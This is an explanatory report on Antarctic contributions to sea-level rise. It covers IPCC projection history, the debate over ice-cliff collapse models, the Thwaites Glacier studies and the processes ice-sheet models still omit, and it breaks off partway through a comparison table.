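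Temperature projections have been more accurate than ice projections. Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* collects scientists' responses to a 2019 article that made a much broader claim than Brysse and colleagues did. The climate scientist Alexis Berg wrote that overall warming had essentially matched projections, but that polar ice had melted faster than early predictions because scientists knew very little about it. Amber Kerr, an agricultural researcher, objected that the article picked out underestimates and ignored accurate predictions and overestimates. Her example of an overestimate was a 1979 guess by Hansen and others that the world would warm by about 3 °C by 2035.

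This difference between temperature and ice is evidence against the idea that a general reluctance to alarm people kept sea-level projections low. Such a reluctance should have lowered temperature projections too, yet Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave found that warming matched the IPCC's best estimates. Missing knowledge explains the difference better. According to the Antarctic Environments Portal, scientists put Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise close to zero until the early 2000s, when new satellites revealed sustained losses. The IPCC did not have these measurements in 1996.

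Scientists had considered a collapse, so missing knowledge does not fully explain why projections left it out. The 1990 report called West Antarctica "of special concern" and noted that its vulnerable ice could raise sea level by about 5 m, though it judged a major outflow unlikely within a century. Scientists lacked a reliable way to calculate the loss, but they chose to treat the unknown contribution as zero, and a preference for undramatic results could well have made that choice feel safer than it was.

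Interviews provide some direct evidence of restraint. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that scientists' own best guesses about climate change were often worse than the figures in IPCC reports. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two of the reports, thought each report had put too little emphasis on extreme possibilities. Neither was an ice-sheet specialist, so their accounts are better evidence of scientific culture than of how the IPCC handled Antarctica.

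In *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections*, Garner, Weiss and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on a larger scale by compiling 74 studies published since 1983. Under high emissions, most of the studies' upper estimates were above the IPCC's. Garner and colleagues see this as a sign of excessive caution, but they also offer other explanations. The IPCC relied most on models that may respond too weakly to warming, and it sometimes reported a narrower range than other researchers did.

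The choice of percentiles can make a large difference to a projection's reported range. In 2013 the IPCC projected a likely rise of 0.52 to 0.98 m by 2100 under high emissions, roughly the 17th to 83rd percentile. If that range came from a bell curve, its 95th percentile would be about 1.15 m. A study that published the same distribution but reported the 95th percentile would seem more alarming because its upper limit would be 17 cm higher. None of these studies' projections has reached its end date yet, so a gap between them and the IPCC's does not show which was closer to the truth.

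The database shows that agreement between studies can be misleading. Upper estimates ranged from 1.3 to 1.8 m in the 1980s, but only from 0.6 to 0.9 m by 2007. Since 2013 the range has widened to 0.5–2.5 m, mainly because researchers became less certain about the ice sheets. Garner and colleagues suggest that the earlier narrowing was premature. It happened just before scientists recognised how quickly the ice could change.

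### What today's record can say about 2100

Satellites now measure ice loss directly, so researchers can ask how far ahead today's rate can help predict future loss. In a study published in *Nature* in June 2026, Felicity McCormack of Monash University and colleagues compared projections from several ice-sheet models to see whether a model's present rate of Antarctic loss predicted its later loss. The present rate was a strong predictor until about 2055, whether emissions were high or low, according to *Antarctic Ice Sheet Monitoring Informs Better Near-Term Sea-Level Rise Adaptation Plans* (Klein, Imdieke and Pearson, 2026).

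After that, the link weakens and is gone by about 2080, according to Jones (2026) in *Antarctica offers 30 years of predictability in sea-level rise*. The ice sheet is so thick that it responds slowly to climate changes, which keeps its losses steady for a few decades. Later, feedbacks such as retreat over a bed that deepens inland can dominate, and these may start at different times in different models.

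McCormack and colleagues conclude that their result rules out an extreme path in the IPCC's 2021 report. On that path, sea level would rise 7 mm a year in 2025 and 13 mm a year by 2055, adding about 30 cm over those 30 years. Observations were already evidence against it, since the rate in 2023 was only about 4.5 mm a year.

The study supports planning for the next 30 years, but "rules out" may be too strong. Monash University's *Antarctica is giving us a warning of sea level rise* quotes McCormack as saying that the models are reliable over this period if they accurately reproduce today's ice loss. Some do not, such as the model of van Calcar and colleagues, which began with an ice sheet that was neither growing nor shrinking. The result also describes how models behave, so if they all leave out a process that can start suddenly, such as the rapid break-up proposed for Hektoria Glacier,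 they could agree closely until 2055 and still be wrong.

Observations over the next decade or two could rule out some of the more extreme proposals. In 2007 Hansen suggested, as an example, that the ice sheets might add 1 cm from 2005 to 2015 and that this amount might double every decade, for a total of about 5 m this century. He could not prove the doubling time, but was confident that it was a better guess than steady growth. The ice sheets alone would then add 4 mm a year from 2025 to 2035, almost as much as the entire rise in 2023. By 2045–2055 they would add 16 mm a year, faster than the IPCC path that McCormack and colleagues reject.

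Rapid retreat could start later than in Hansen's example, so a failure of that example would not show that the ice will stay stable to 2100. Even in a model with cliff collapse, Kopp and colleagues found only a weak link between Antarctica's losses by 2050 and by 2100. The projections that Garner and colleagues collected also diverge over time, with estimates of the 95th percentile ranging from 0.21 to 0.48 m for 2050 and from 0.53 to 2.43 m for 2100.

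*IPCC Projections of 2100 Sea-level Rise May Be Too Conservative*, a summary by the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, describes a study that related the rate of sea-level rise to global temperature from 1850 to 2017. Extending that relationship suggests that the IPCC's maximum of 1.1 m by 2100 is too low, even without abrupt ice loss. This method avoids modeling each process, but it assumes that the ocean and ice will keep responding to warming as they did in the past. Hansen pointed out that a straight-line relationship fitted the 20th century well because expanding seawater and melting mountain glaciers caused most of the rise. If ice sheets become the main cause, that relationship could fail, and the data used to fit it would show little sign of the change.

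## What happened when ice-cliff collapse was added to a model?

In *Contribution of Antarctica to past and future sea-level rise*, DeConto and Pollard (2016) added hydrofracture and the collapse of ice cliffs to an Antarctic model. They could not test the model against recent sea-level records because cliff collapse has hardly begun, so they used sea levels from much warmer periods in the distant past. They projected that Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100, several times what most other models gave. Five years later, they and their colleagues cut the figure to about a third of a metre, and other researchers have since questioned whether cliffs will collapse in this way at all this century.

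### The model and its tests

DeConto and Pollard's earlier model included marine ice-sheet instability but lost too little ice in warm periods. Geological evidence suggests that Antarctica added about 3.6 to 7.4 m to sea level in the last interglacial, while the model gave about 1 m. In the mid-Pliocene, about 3 million years ago, Antarctica may have added 5 to 20 m, and the model gave about 7 m. When they added the new processes, Antarctica's simulated contribution in the last interglacial rose from 1.1 to 6.1 m under the same climate.

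In the new model, rain and meltwater deepen the crevasses in ice shelves until the shelves break up. Where this leaves a tall cliff, the model removes ice from the front at a speed that depends on the cliff's height above the water. Nothing happens below 80 m. Between 80 and 100 m, the speed is

V × (height − 80) ÷ 20

and above 100 m it stays at V. The model also adjusts for crevasses and for any remaining support from floating ice. DeConto and Pollard used 3 km a year as their standard value of V, well below the speed at which Jakobshavn Isbræ sheds ice.

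To explore the uncertainty, they varied three settings: how strongly warm water melts the ice shelves, how much meltwater deepens crevasses, and V. They gave each setting four values (0, 1, 3 and 5 km a year for V), which made 64 versions of the model. They ran every version through both warm periods and rejected those whose sea-level contribution fell outside the geological range.

Because the Pliocene evidence is so uncertain, they tested the model versions against two Pliocene targets. Of these versions, 29 met the target of 5–15 m, but only 15 met the target of 10–20 m. The table shows the average Antarctic contribution by 2100 for each group, with the standard deviation.

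| Emissions scenario | 29 versions, lower Pliocene target (cm) | 15 versions, higher Pliocene target (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Low (RCP2.6) | 2 ± 13 | 11 ± 11 |
| Moderate (RCP4.5) | 26 ± 28 | 49 ± 20 |
| Very high (RCP8.5) | 64 ± 49 | 105 ± 30 |

Under very high emissions, choosing a 5 m higher target for sea level in the Pliocene, 3 million years ago, added 41 cm to the projection for 2100. That increase is more than most other models gave for Antarctica's whole contribution.

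The projections also depended on when the air would become warm enough to melt the surface of the ice shelves. In a run with standard settings and very high emissions, meltwater was breaking up shelves by the middle of this century, and Antarctica added 77 cm to sea level by 2100. The ocean warming in that scenario was not enough on its own to cause a major retreat.

DeConto and Pollard wrote that their rates of ice loss "should not be viewed as actual predictions", but as possible ranges of behaviour. The model reproduced the recent retreat in the Amundsen Sea only when they made the water there 3 °C warmer than in their ocean model. They also listed missing processes that could slow the loss, such as icebergs jamming in front of the cliffs and local sea level changing as the ice sheet shrinks.

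### From ice-sheet runs to a sea-level projection

Kopp and colleagues, who included DeConto and Pollard, used the 29 versions to project total sea-level rise. They took their own 2014 projection and replaced only the Antarctic part, which had come from expert judgement. Boston and California had already done something similar in their assessments. The table gives medians for the total rise since 2000, with the 5th–95th percentile range in brackets.

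| Year and emissions | 2014 projection (cm) | With the new Antarctic runs (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 2050, very high | 29 (21–39) | 31 (17–48) |
| 2100, low | 49 (28–84) | 56 (26–98) |
| 2100, moderate | 59 (35–95) | 91 (50–158) |
| 2100, very high | 79 (51–123) | 146 (93–243) |

The new runs barely changed the median sea-level projection for 2050, but under very high emissions they nearly doubled the median for 2100. They also widened the gap between the low and very high emissions scenarios in 2100 from 30 to 90 cm.

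Cliff collapse accounts for only part of the increase. Some of the 29 versions passed the tests with V set to zero, meaning no cliff collapse, and their median for 2100 was still about 125 cm. So 46 of the extra 67 cm remained without it. This split is rough because versions without cliff collapse may have needed other settings, such as stronger ocean melting, to pass. With V at its highest, 5 km a year, the median was 213 cm.

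Kopp and colleagues called the results "simulation frequency distributions" and said they were not well-constructed probability distributions. The mix of runs depended on choices made for other purposes. DeConto and Pollard had picked a few somewhat arbitrary values for each setting and gave every version that passed the same weight, however well it fitted the evidence. If they had tried 0, 1, 2 and 3 km a year for V instead of 0, 1, 3 and 5, the median would probably have been lower, even with no new evidence about ice.

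No run allowed cliffs to retreat faster than 5 km a year, which is less than half the rate at which Jakobshavn loses ice from its front. The upper tail of the projections may therefore be too short, even if the median is too high. Kopp and colleagues advised against using these figures on their own as a new best estimate.

They also asked how soon observations could show which path Antarctica is on. The 2014 projection assumed that ice loss speeds up steadily, so the rate early in the century determines the total at the end. In the new runs, Antarctica's contribution by 2100 had almost no correlation with its contribution by 2020 (−0.08) and only a weak one with its contribution by 2050 (0.26). Squaring 0.26 gives about 0.07, so differences in ice loss by 2050 would account for only about 7% of the variation in 2100.

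The link is weak because, in the model, warm water does most of the damage to ice shelves early in the century and surface meltwater does most of it later. A version of the model that is sensitive to warm water need not be sensitive to meltwater. As a result, paths to 50 cm and 200 cm of total rise by 2100 do not clearly separate until around 2050, whereas in the 2014 projection they separate in the 2020s.

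### Did the past require cliff collapse?

The main argument for adding cliff collapse was that the model could not match past sea levels without it. Edwards, Brandon and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Antarctic ice loss due to marine ice-cliff instability*, tested this by using an emulator of the 2016 model to estimate results for far more combinations of the three settings than the original 64. They kept the original rules for shelf loss and cliff retreat, and treated every value within the settings' original ranges as equally likely. They added a third test against the ice loss that satellites measured from 1992 to 2017, and widened the acceptable range in each test to allow for errors in the model.

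About 55% of the versions with cliff collapse passed all three tests, but so did 51% of those without it. Past sea levels therefore could neither confirm cliff collapse nor rule it out. This result depends partly on how lenient the tests were. After Edwards and colleagues allowed for model error, the Pliocene test rejected none of the versions.

Edwards and colleagues also found that, with cliff collapse and very high emissions, the most likely Antarctic contribution by 2100 was 45 cm. That figure alone understates the risk because the distribution has a long upper tail, with a 71% chance of more than 50 cm and a 36% chance of more than 1 m. Another group had fitted a bell curve to the 2016 results for the higher Pliocene target and got 96% and 65% for the same thresholds. Edwards and colleagues argued that neither the bell curve nor the higher target was justified.

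Without cliff collapse, the median was 21 cm and the 95th percentile was below 43 cm, in line with other models. After 2100 the results diverged, and even without cliff collapse the emulator gave about 4 m by 2200 under very high emissions, more than twice as much as another Antarctic model. Edwards and colleagues suspected that the 2016 model was too sensitive to very strong warming of the air, which would be a separate problem from its treatment of cliffs.

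Clerc, Minchew and Behn (2019), in *Marine ice cliff instability mitigated by slow removal of ice shelves*, argued that the height at which cliffs fail depends on how fast the ice shelf disappears. If that takes longer than a few days, the ice behind the shelf has time to flow instead of cracking. Their modelling produced two height limits that DeConto and colleagues cite, 60 m for badly damaged ice and more than 500 m for flawless ice exposed slowly. A limit of 90 m would require the shelf to disappear in under an hour, and even Larsen B took weeks to collapse.

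### The 2021 revision

DeConto, Pollard and a larger team published a revised version of the model in 2021. They tested 14 values each for the effect of meltwater on crevasses and the maximum speed of cliff retreat, raising the upper limit on that speed from 5 to 13 km a year to match Jakobshavn. Of the 196 resulting versions, 33 failed to match recent satellite measurements, another 44 failed the last interglacial test, and 10 more failed the Pliocene test, which left 109.

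Under very high emissions, the median Antarctic contribution by 2100 was 34 cm, down from 64 or 105 cm in the 2016 model, depending on the Pliocene target. It fell even though cliffs could now retreat more than twice as fast. DeConto and colleagues attribute the drop to better model physics and a new simulation of the air over Antarctica, in which surface melting begins about 25 years later. The median still reaches 1 m by 2125, close to the 2016 model's result for 2100 with the higher Pliocene target. Much of the revision is therefore a delay, which changes a forecast for 2100 much more than one for 2200.

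At lower levels of warming, cliff collapse has little effect on the median. If warming stops at 2 °C, Antarctica adds 9 cm to sea level by 2100. At 3 °C the median is 15 cm, but in about 10% of the runs West Antarctica begins a major retreat before 2100, and the 90th percentile is 33 cm.

The team disagreed with Edwards and colleagues about past ice loss. Without cliff collapse, the team's revised model could reproduce today's ice loss but not the losses of the last interglacial or the Pliocene. They pointed out that Edwards and colleagues had used a lower Pliocene range than newer evidence supports. The team's own range was 11 to 21 m.

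This reply is fair for the Pliocene but weaker for the last interglacial. DeConto and Pollard found in 2016 that ocean melting was the main control on ice loss in that period. Edwards and colleagues let the strength of ocean melting vary up to ten times its standard value, whereas the 2021 team fixed it at a single value based on simulations of the end of the last ice age. That may have left cliff collapse as the only way for the model to lose enough ice. Rerunning the 2021 tests with varied ocean melting would show whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

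The evidence from the last interglacial is also thin. The 2021 target for that period, 3.1 to 6.1 m, comes only from corals in the Seychelles, and the team expects further work to refine it. In the team's simulations, the last interglacial is warm enough for the whole West Antarctic Ice Sheet to retreat. *The Ronne Ice Shelf survived the last interglacial* (2025) reports a finding that is hard to reconcile with a complete loss of the ice behind that shelf, though it would not rule out a large loss on the Amundsen Sea side.

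Even if the ancient evidence requires cliff collapse, it cannot show how fast cliffs retreat. When DeConto and colleagues doubled the maximum retreat speed from 13 to 26 km a year, the simulated ice sheet lost no more ice in the last interglacial, because the vulnerable ice was already gone at the lower limit. The tests can reject versions of the model that lose too little ice over thousands of years, but they can't show whether the loss took a century or a millennium. DeConto and colleagues conclude that Antarctic cliffs could retreat faster than any seen in Greenland, which would raise their projections substantially.

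### Thwaites without its ice shelf

Until 2024, all projections that included cliff collapse came from one model. *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability* (Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024) tested cliff collapse in three other models, mainly on Thwaites Glacier. These models used a grid spacing of 1 to 1.5 km near the coast instead of 10 km.

They also used a different rule for cliffs, which Crawford, Benn and colleagues (2021) derived from detailed simulations of how ice bends and breaks in *Marine ice-cliff instability modeling shows mixed-mode ice-cliff failure*. Under this rule, cliffs stay intact up to 135 m above the water. Above that height, the retreat speed rises steeply and has no maximum. Compared with the 2016 rule, collapse starts later but can eventually become much faster.

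In the first experiment, Morlighem and colleagues removed every ice shelf in the region at once and ran the models for 100 years. They did not let the shelves grow back, and they left out the icebergs and sea ice that might have supported the cliffs. In all three models, the front of Thwaites stayed close to where it started.

One reason is that the glacier now rests on a fairly shallow ridge, so only a few places had cliffs above 135 m. Losing its shelf also made the ice flow up to 3 km a year faster, which in most places replaced ice at the front at least as fast as cliff collapse could remove it. The faster flow stretched the glacier, thinning it by more than 100 m a year near the front, so the cliffs soon became lower.

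In the second, harsher experiment, Morlighem and colleagues first forced the grounding line to retreat by 1 km a year for 50 years, into water more than 1,000 m deep, and then removed the floating ice. This left large stretches of cliff taller than 135 m. The front retreated slightly for a couple of years and then stopped, again because the ice sped up and thinned.

They found that cliffs would have to break away 25 times as fast as the rule allows to cause an unstoppable retreat. For a cliff just over the limit, the rule gives only about 1 m a day, and 25 times that is about 9 km a year, still slower than Jakobshavn sheds ice. But for the tallest cliffs in the first experiment, which lost 6 to 7 m a day, the same factor gives 55 to 64 km a year, far beyond anything observed.

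If Crawford's rule is about right, the experiments are strong evidence that Thwaites will not collapse through cliff failure this century. Morlighem and colleagues call their scenario "worst-case". That describes how they removed the ice shelves and which settings they chose within the rule, but the rule itself probably makes cliffs too stable. Crawford and colleagues call it conservative, meaning that real cliffs may fail at lower heights and retreat faster. The models also left out ordinary iceberg calving from cliffs below 135 m. The results do not rule out marine ice-sheet instability, which could still cause Thwaites to retreat over several centuries.

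### The 2016 rule on a finer grid

With the 135 m limit, it remained unclear whether Thwaites would have collapsed under the original rule, in which cliffs begin to fail at 80 m. In *The potential of marine ice cliff instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited*, Sun and Gudmundsson (2026) simulated the Amundsen Sea glaciers for 100 years under that rule, with V at 3 km a year. They used one of Morlighem and colleagues' three models and varied the assumptions about the ice shelves. The table gives the resulting sea-level rise, which they stress is not a prediction.

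| Ice shelves | Cliff rule used? | Sea-level rise after 100 years (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Fronts held in their present places | No | 3 |
| Removed continuously | No | 8 |
| Kept, with fronts free to move | Yes | about 40 |
| Removed once, at the start | Yes | about 63 |
| Removed continuously | Yes | about 130 |

The last two rows support the 2016 projections less than they appear to, because most of the ice loss in the fourth row came unexpectedly from slow-flowing ice in Ellsworth Land. Flow there could not replace the ice that the rule removed. When the shelves disappeared at the start, the fronts of Thwaites and Pine Island retreated only briefly. Within a few years the ice had thinned until its cliffs were below 80 m, and the fronts advanced again, although the grounding lines behind them mostly kept retreating.

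Cliffs taller than 80 m already stand along parts of that coast. According to the rule, they should be retreating by hundreds of metres to kilometres a year, yet satellites show that their fronts have hardly moved in recent decades. Errors in the ice-thickness map might explain part of the mismatch. Sun and Gudmundsson conclude that the rule is not valid for present-day Antarctica and that nobody should apply it unmodified.

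Their study tests the cliff rule by itself. The original model also adjusted the limit for crevasses and buttressing, and the 2021 version allowed speeds up to 13 km a year. Sun and Gudmundsson do not show how either change would affect the results on their finer grid.

The outcome also depends on whether the shelves can grow back. When Sun and Gudmundsson removed every new shelf as it formed, the region lost all its ice in about 100 years, although the retreat again began in slow-flowing areas. DeConto and colleagues expect new shelves to stay vulnerable to warm water and surface melting, and note that Jakobshavn and Crane Glacier have not regrown lasting shelves. How often a warmer climate would destroy new shelves may therefore matter as much as the height at which cliffs fail.

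Sun and Gudmundsson's results on grid size make the older projections harder to interpret. When they continuously removed the shelves and used no cliff rule, the region collapsed within 250 years on grids finer than 2 km, but not on coarser ones. A 10 km grid could therefore make ice loss too slow, even while the cliff rule makes it too fast. DeConto and colleagues had reported that grids from 1 to 10 km gave similar losses for Thwaites and Pine Island over 100 years. Their model sets the flow across the grounding line with Schoof's formula, which reduces the effect of grid size but can be badly wrong where a shelf buttresses the ice.

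Sun and Gudmundsson also describe a 2025 study by Rosier and colleagues, which used the older cliff rule together with other calving rules and found no period of accelerated ice-front retreat, even under very high emissions. That study left out the slow-flowing areas where Sun and Gudmundsson saw most of the loss, so the two studies agree about the large glaciers.

### From too low to too high

A forecast that leaves out cliff collapse will be too low if cliffs do collapse. But including it can cause a larger error, because the model then needs a number for the collapse, and that number may be wrong. Suppose emissions are very high and Antarctica adds 34 cm to sea level by 2100, the median from 2021. The two averages from 2016, which included cliff collapse, would then be 30 and 71 cm too high. The median without it, 21 cm, would be only 13 cm too low, and so would have been the better forecast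 even if cliff collapse is real.

If Antarctica instead adds 80 cm, the forecast without cliff collapse would be 59 cm too low, the lower 2016 average 16 cm too low, and the higher one 25 cm too high. The lower average is more accurate than the forecast without cliff collapse only if Antarctica adds more than about 43 cm, and the higher one only if it adds more than 63 cm.

The later work suggests that the 2016 figures for 2100 are too high. The team's own revision lowered them, and in both sets of finer simulations the large glaciers thinned before their cliffs could keep collapsing. But this evidence counts more against particular rules for cliff collapse than against the process itself. Crawford's rule may be too slow, the 2016 rule removes ice that has stayed in place, and nobody knows which rule would suit an Antarctic coast that had lost its ice shelves.

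Modellers who add such a process can at least publish results with and without it, as Edwards and colleagues did. Planners can then see that adding cliff collapse raises the 95th percentile from under 43 cm to well over a metre, and that the increase depends on a rule no one has yet matched to the real coast.

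## Which processes do current ice-sheet models still leave out?

Most ice-sheet models omit or simplify several processes, including cliff collapse. They also tend to simplify how far inland seawater melts the ice and how meltwater changes the ocean around Antarctica. In 2026, researchers estimated how much a few of these gaps affect projections for 2100, and their results range from 1 or 2 mm of sea-level rise to roughly 20 cm.

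### What the ensembles contain

The IPCC's 2021 projections for the ice sheets rely mainly on the multi-model project ISMIP6, whose successor, ISMIP7, is now in development. Aschwanden, Bartholomaus and colleagues (2021) examined how well ISMIP6 had done in *A roadmap towards credible projections of ice sheet contribution to sea level*. The project's 21 groups contributed 37 models of Greenland and Antarctica. They used the same data on future air and ocean conditions, but each group chose how to set up the present-day ice sheet in its models.

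Aschwanden and colleagues compared the ice loss since 2000 in the ISMIP6 simulations with satellite measurements. In Greenland, the measured loss followed the 95th percentile of the simulations, so about 19 in 20 simulations lost too little ice. In Antarctica, the simulations were spread far more widely than the uncertainty in the measurements, and many did not fit the record. They saw no reason to expect a model's current bias to disappear later, and they did not think the IPCC should have used ISMIP6 as its consensus estimate. Some of them had taken part in ISMIP6, and they noted that its Greenland experiments had never aimed to reproduce past losses.

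A model can match the past poorly because it misrepresents processes other than ice flow. In the public discussion of the paper, the polar scientist Andrew Shepherd pointed out that the IPCC's 2013 projections had also underestimated ice loss, and that researchers had traced this mainly to surface mass balance.

The ensemble probably also understates the uncertainty. ISMIP6 invited each group to submit many versions of its model, but none submitted more than three, most likely for lack of money. A separate study varied the settings of a single Greenland model under very high emissions, and the middle half of the results for 2100 spanned as much as 12.9 cm. The equivalent range across the ISMIP6 models was only 3.4 cm.

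Coulon, Klose and colleagues (2025) addressed some of these criticisms in *From short-term uncertainties to long-term certainties in the future evolution*. They ran two Antarctic models 1,400 times with varied settings, starting each run in 1950, and gave more weight to the runs that best matched observed changes in ice mass. After this weighting, the models' median losses for 1992–2020 were 77 and 59 billion tonnes a year, still below the observed 92 ± 18 billion.

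Even this partial match hides regional errors. One of the two models lost too little ice in West Antarctica, so the weighting favoured runs that compensated by losing too much on the Antarctic Peninsula. Matching the total better does not necessarily make those runs better at simulating the glaciers that matter most for the future.

Some omissions are deliberate. In *The effect of the present-day imbalance on schematic and climate forced simulations*, van den Akker, Lipscomb and colleagues did not let ice-shelf fronts advance in their Antarctic model and ignored hydrofracture, because no calving rule works well everywhere. The table lists the main gaps that these three teams and others describe.

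| Process | Usual treatment in models | Likely effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Seawater under grounded ice | Ocean melting stops at or near the grounding line | Faster loss |
| Break-up of ice shelves by meltwater and damage | Left out | Faster loss |
| Collapse of tall ice cliffs | Left out | Faster loss, by a disputed amount |
| Icebergs and sea ice jammed against the front | Left out or very simple | Slower loss |
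| Rapid uplift of the bedrock | Rigid or slowly rising bed | Usually slower loss |
| Changes that meltwater causes in the ocean | Ocean conditions set in advance | Faster in some regions, slower in others |
| Water flowing beneath the ice sheet | Left out or very simple | Could go either way |

### A grounding zone at Thwaites Glacier

In October 2026 Mattia Poinelli, Eric Rignot and four colleagues published a model of Thwaites that includes melting by seawater under grounded ice. According to UC Irvine (2026), where Poinelli did the work, they replaced the usual grounding line with a grounding zone 4 to 6 km wide, in which tides pump warm water beneath the ice. An earlier analysis of radar images from 2023 guided this choice. It had found a tidal zone 2 to 6 km wide, with irregular intrusions reaching up to another 6 km inland.

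Earlier models struggled to reproduce the retreat, acceleration and thinning of Thwaites Glacier all at once. The glacier's main trunk has retreated by about 25 km since 1996. A team calibrated a model of the glacier against more than 20 years of observations, and *In West Antarctica, a Thwaites Glacier model checked against 27 years* (Villellas, 2026) mentions 105 runs covering 1996 to 2023.

With the grounding zone included, Thwaites adds up to 30 mm to sea level by 2100 even if the climate warms no further, about twice as much as in earlier projections. The Mouginot Ridge, a high point on the seabed, is holding the glacier's main trunk in place for now. In the simulations, the glacier has a 60% chance of coming off this ridge by 2100. It would then retreat to the next high point over a bed that mostly deepens inland.

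The extra 15 mm or so is only about 2% of the IPCC's median projection of 0.77 m for total sea-level rise under high emissions. But 30 mm is a lot for a single glacier, since it averages about 0.4 mm a year, roughly what all of Antarctica contributed in 2006–2018. If the glacier retreats from its ridge late in the century, most of the resulting ice loss would come after 2100.

NASA JPL's *NASA Study Refines Projections for Thwaites Glacier* (2026) describes the same work more cautiously than UC Irvine, which announced that melting was "worse than thought" and that the projection was twice previous estimates. NASA JPL, whose researchers helped develop the model, wrote that the contribution was as much as twice current projections "in some model simulations", and higher than "some previous estimates". NASA's wording fits better with "up to 30 mm", which suggests the top of a range. Villellas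 gives 30 ± 6 mm, so the figure may be the average of the runs that lost the most ice, and treating it as a best estimate would be risky.

UC Irvine states that the reconstructed change since the 1990s is four times as large as in traditional models, whereas NASA JPL states that the new model matches the satellite data four times more closely. Both claims would be true if, for example, a traditional model reproduced 20% of the observed change and the new one 80%, because the error would also shrink by a factor of four, from 80% to 20%. But a model could also produce four times the change and badly overshoot the observations, so the claim about accuracy is more useful.

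### Does matching the past show that the process is right?

Rignot predicted in 2024 that adding this process would help models reproduce the past 25 years much better. Because he made the prediction before the team published the model, its success is stronger evidence than an explanation found afterwards. But the team calibrated the model to the same record, and a calibrated model can match the past for the wrong reason.

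Thwaites, for instance, may still be responding to an event decades ago. Williams, Trevers and colleagues (2026) write in *Thwaites Glacier loses ice even without ocean melting* that Thwaites and Pine Island began retreating together in the mid-20th century, when Pine Island came off an underwater ridge. If a simulation starts in the 1990s without this long-running retreat, the modeller may need to add melting to compensate.

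Measurements of the melting are mixed. Scientific American's *Antarctica's 'Doomsday Glacier' May Be More Prone to Melting Than Expected* describes how one team lowered instruments through a hole in the ice near the grounding line and another sent in an underwater robot. Both found that much of the ice was melting more slowly than previously estimated, because the currents were weak and layers of colder water kept warmth away from the ice. Both teams worked under the eastern ice shelf, so conditions under the main trunk may differ.

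The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration (ITGC) reports much stronger melting on the walls of crevasses and on steps in the underside of the ice, so a few measurements can easily miss the places that melt fastest. *Contrasting melt regime in the Ice Grounding Zone of Thwaites Glacier* reports modelled melt rates that agree with satellite estimates, which supports the case for vigorous melting in the grounding zone. However, satellites measure changes in the ice surface, and researchers have to infer melting from those changes.

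The projection also depends on which observations the modellers try to match. Van den Akker and colleagues cite three studies which concluded that no model can perfectly fit the measured thickness, speed and thinning of the ice together, because the three datasets are inconsistent with each other. Modellers therefore have to choose which measurements to match most closely. In a recent study of Thwaites, models calibrated to changes in ice height projected the largest future losses, while those calibrated only to ice speed projected smaller and steadier ones. Goldberg, who worked on the study, told sciencenews.dk that the calibration method "changes the future you get". Some of the doubling that UC Irvine reports could therefore come from the choice of data.

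Melting near the grounding line is also partly a numerical problem. The line usually crosses grid cells, leaving them part grounded and part floating, and modellers disagree about whether to apply ocean melting in those cells. Van den Akker and colleagues describe one set of tests in which applying it exaggerated the retreat, and another in which it made their model less sensitive to grid size.

On a coarse grid, projected sea-level rise can depend heavily on whether a model includes melting in partly floating cells. Gao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the impact of sub-ice shelf melt on Antarctic ice sheet spin-up*, ran an Antarctic model with 16 km cells. Under very high emissions, the model projected that Antarctica would add 0.20 m to sea level by 2100 without melting in those cells and 0.44 m with it. A grounding zone 4 to 6 km wide would fit inside one 16 km cell, so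 a model that applies melting to partly floating cells could already include melting upstream of the grounding line by accident.

It is therefore unclear how much of the doubled projection comes from seawater under the ice. Researchers could test this by calibrating a model without a grounding zone to the same record, using stronger melting under the ice shelf or a more slippery bed. If that model also projected about 30 mm, the increase would come more from matching the recent losses than from the new process.

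### Meltwater that changes the ocean

Most climate projections treat ice-shelf melting as an input that does not respond to the changing ocean. The University of Maryland's *Scientists Identify Hidden Accelerant in Antarctic Ice Loss* (2026) describes a study in which Madeleine Youngs and colleagues let melting and the ocean affect each other. In some places, cold, dense water near the seabed keeps warmer deep water away from the ice. Meltwater dilutes and weakens this cold layer, so more warm water reaches the ice and melts more of it.

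This feedback speeds up melting in the Weddell Sea, but at first it slows melting in the Amundsen Sea, where Thwaites Glacier ends. Meltwater from further along the coast forms a cold, fresh barrier that shields the ice. This protection depends on heavy melting elsewhere, which could itself raise sea level.

Existing sea-level warnings may be too low, as the university's announcement suggests, but the study does not yet show by how much. Youngs called it "just a first investigation", and her team is still preparing detailed simulations up to 2100.

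Hattermann and colleagues reported in 2026 that channels under ice shelves can trap warm water. These channels are usually much narrower than the 16 km grid cells in many Antarctic models, so those models have to average over them.

### How the starting point changes the result

Gao and colleagues mainly wanted to test the effect of a model's starting conditions. They prepared the same model twice, once with measured melt rates under the ice shelves and once with rates calculated from ocean temperature and salinity. The two simulated ice sheets matched the real one about equally well, with typical errors of 89 and 87 m in thickness and 270 and 267 m a year in speed. From 2015 onwards, the researchers calculated melting the same way in both.

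Antarctica adds 0.20–0.52 m to sea level by 2100 in the version prepared with measured melt rates, and 0–0.32 m in the other. Gao and colleagues put the difference at about 0.18 m, or 57%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the higher range includes newer climate scenarios with more warming. For the older scenarios, which both versions used, that range is 0.20–0.44 m.

The measured melt rate under the Thwaites ice shelf was about 5 m a year higher than the calculated one. During the preparation runs, the higher rate moved the glacier's grounding line about 30 km inland and left the ice warmer at its base and quicker to slide. The first version then matched the glacier's ice volume better but its speed worse, so present-day observations do not clearly favour either version. The two simulated ice sheets look almost the same today, but by 2100 the difference between them was about twelve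 times as large as the grounding zone's effect on the Thwaites projection.

### Centimetres or a metre

Some omissions have little effect on projections for this century. Getraer, Morlighem and Goldberg (2026) found in *Is Coupled Ice–Ocean Modeling Needed to Improve Projections of Thwaites Glacier?* that simulating the ice and the ocean separately changed the projected ice loss from Thwaites by less than 10%. They argue that linking the two should not be a priority for improving projections of this glacier.

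The table compares the sizes of the effects. The last row uses Edwards and colleagues' results for very high emissions, described in the previous section.

| Omission or modelling choice | Area | Difference in sea-level rise by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ice and ocean simulated separately | Thwaites | 0.1–0.2 cm |
| Grounding zone 4–6 km wide | Thwaites | about 1.5 cm |
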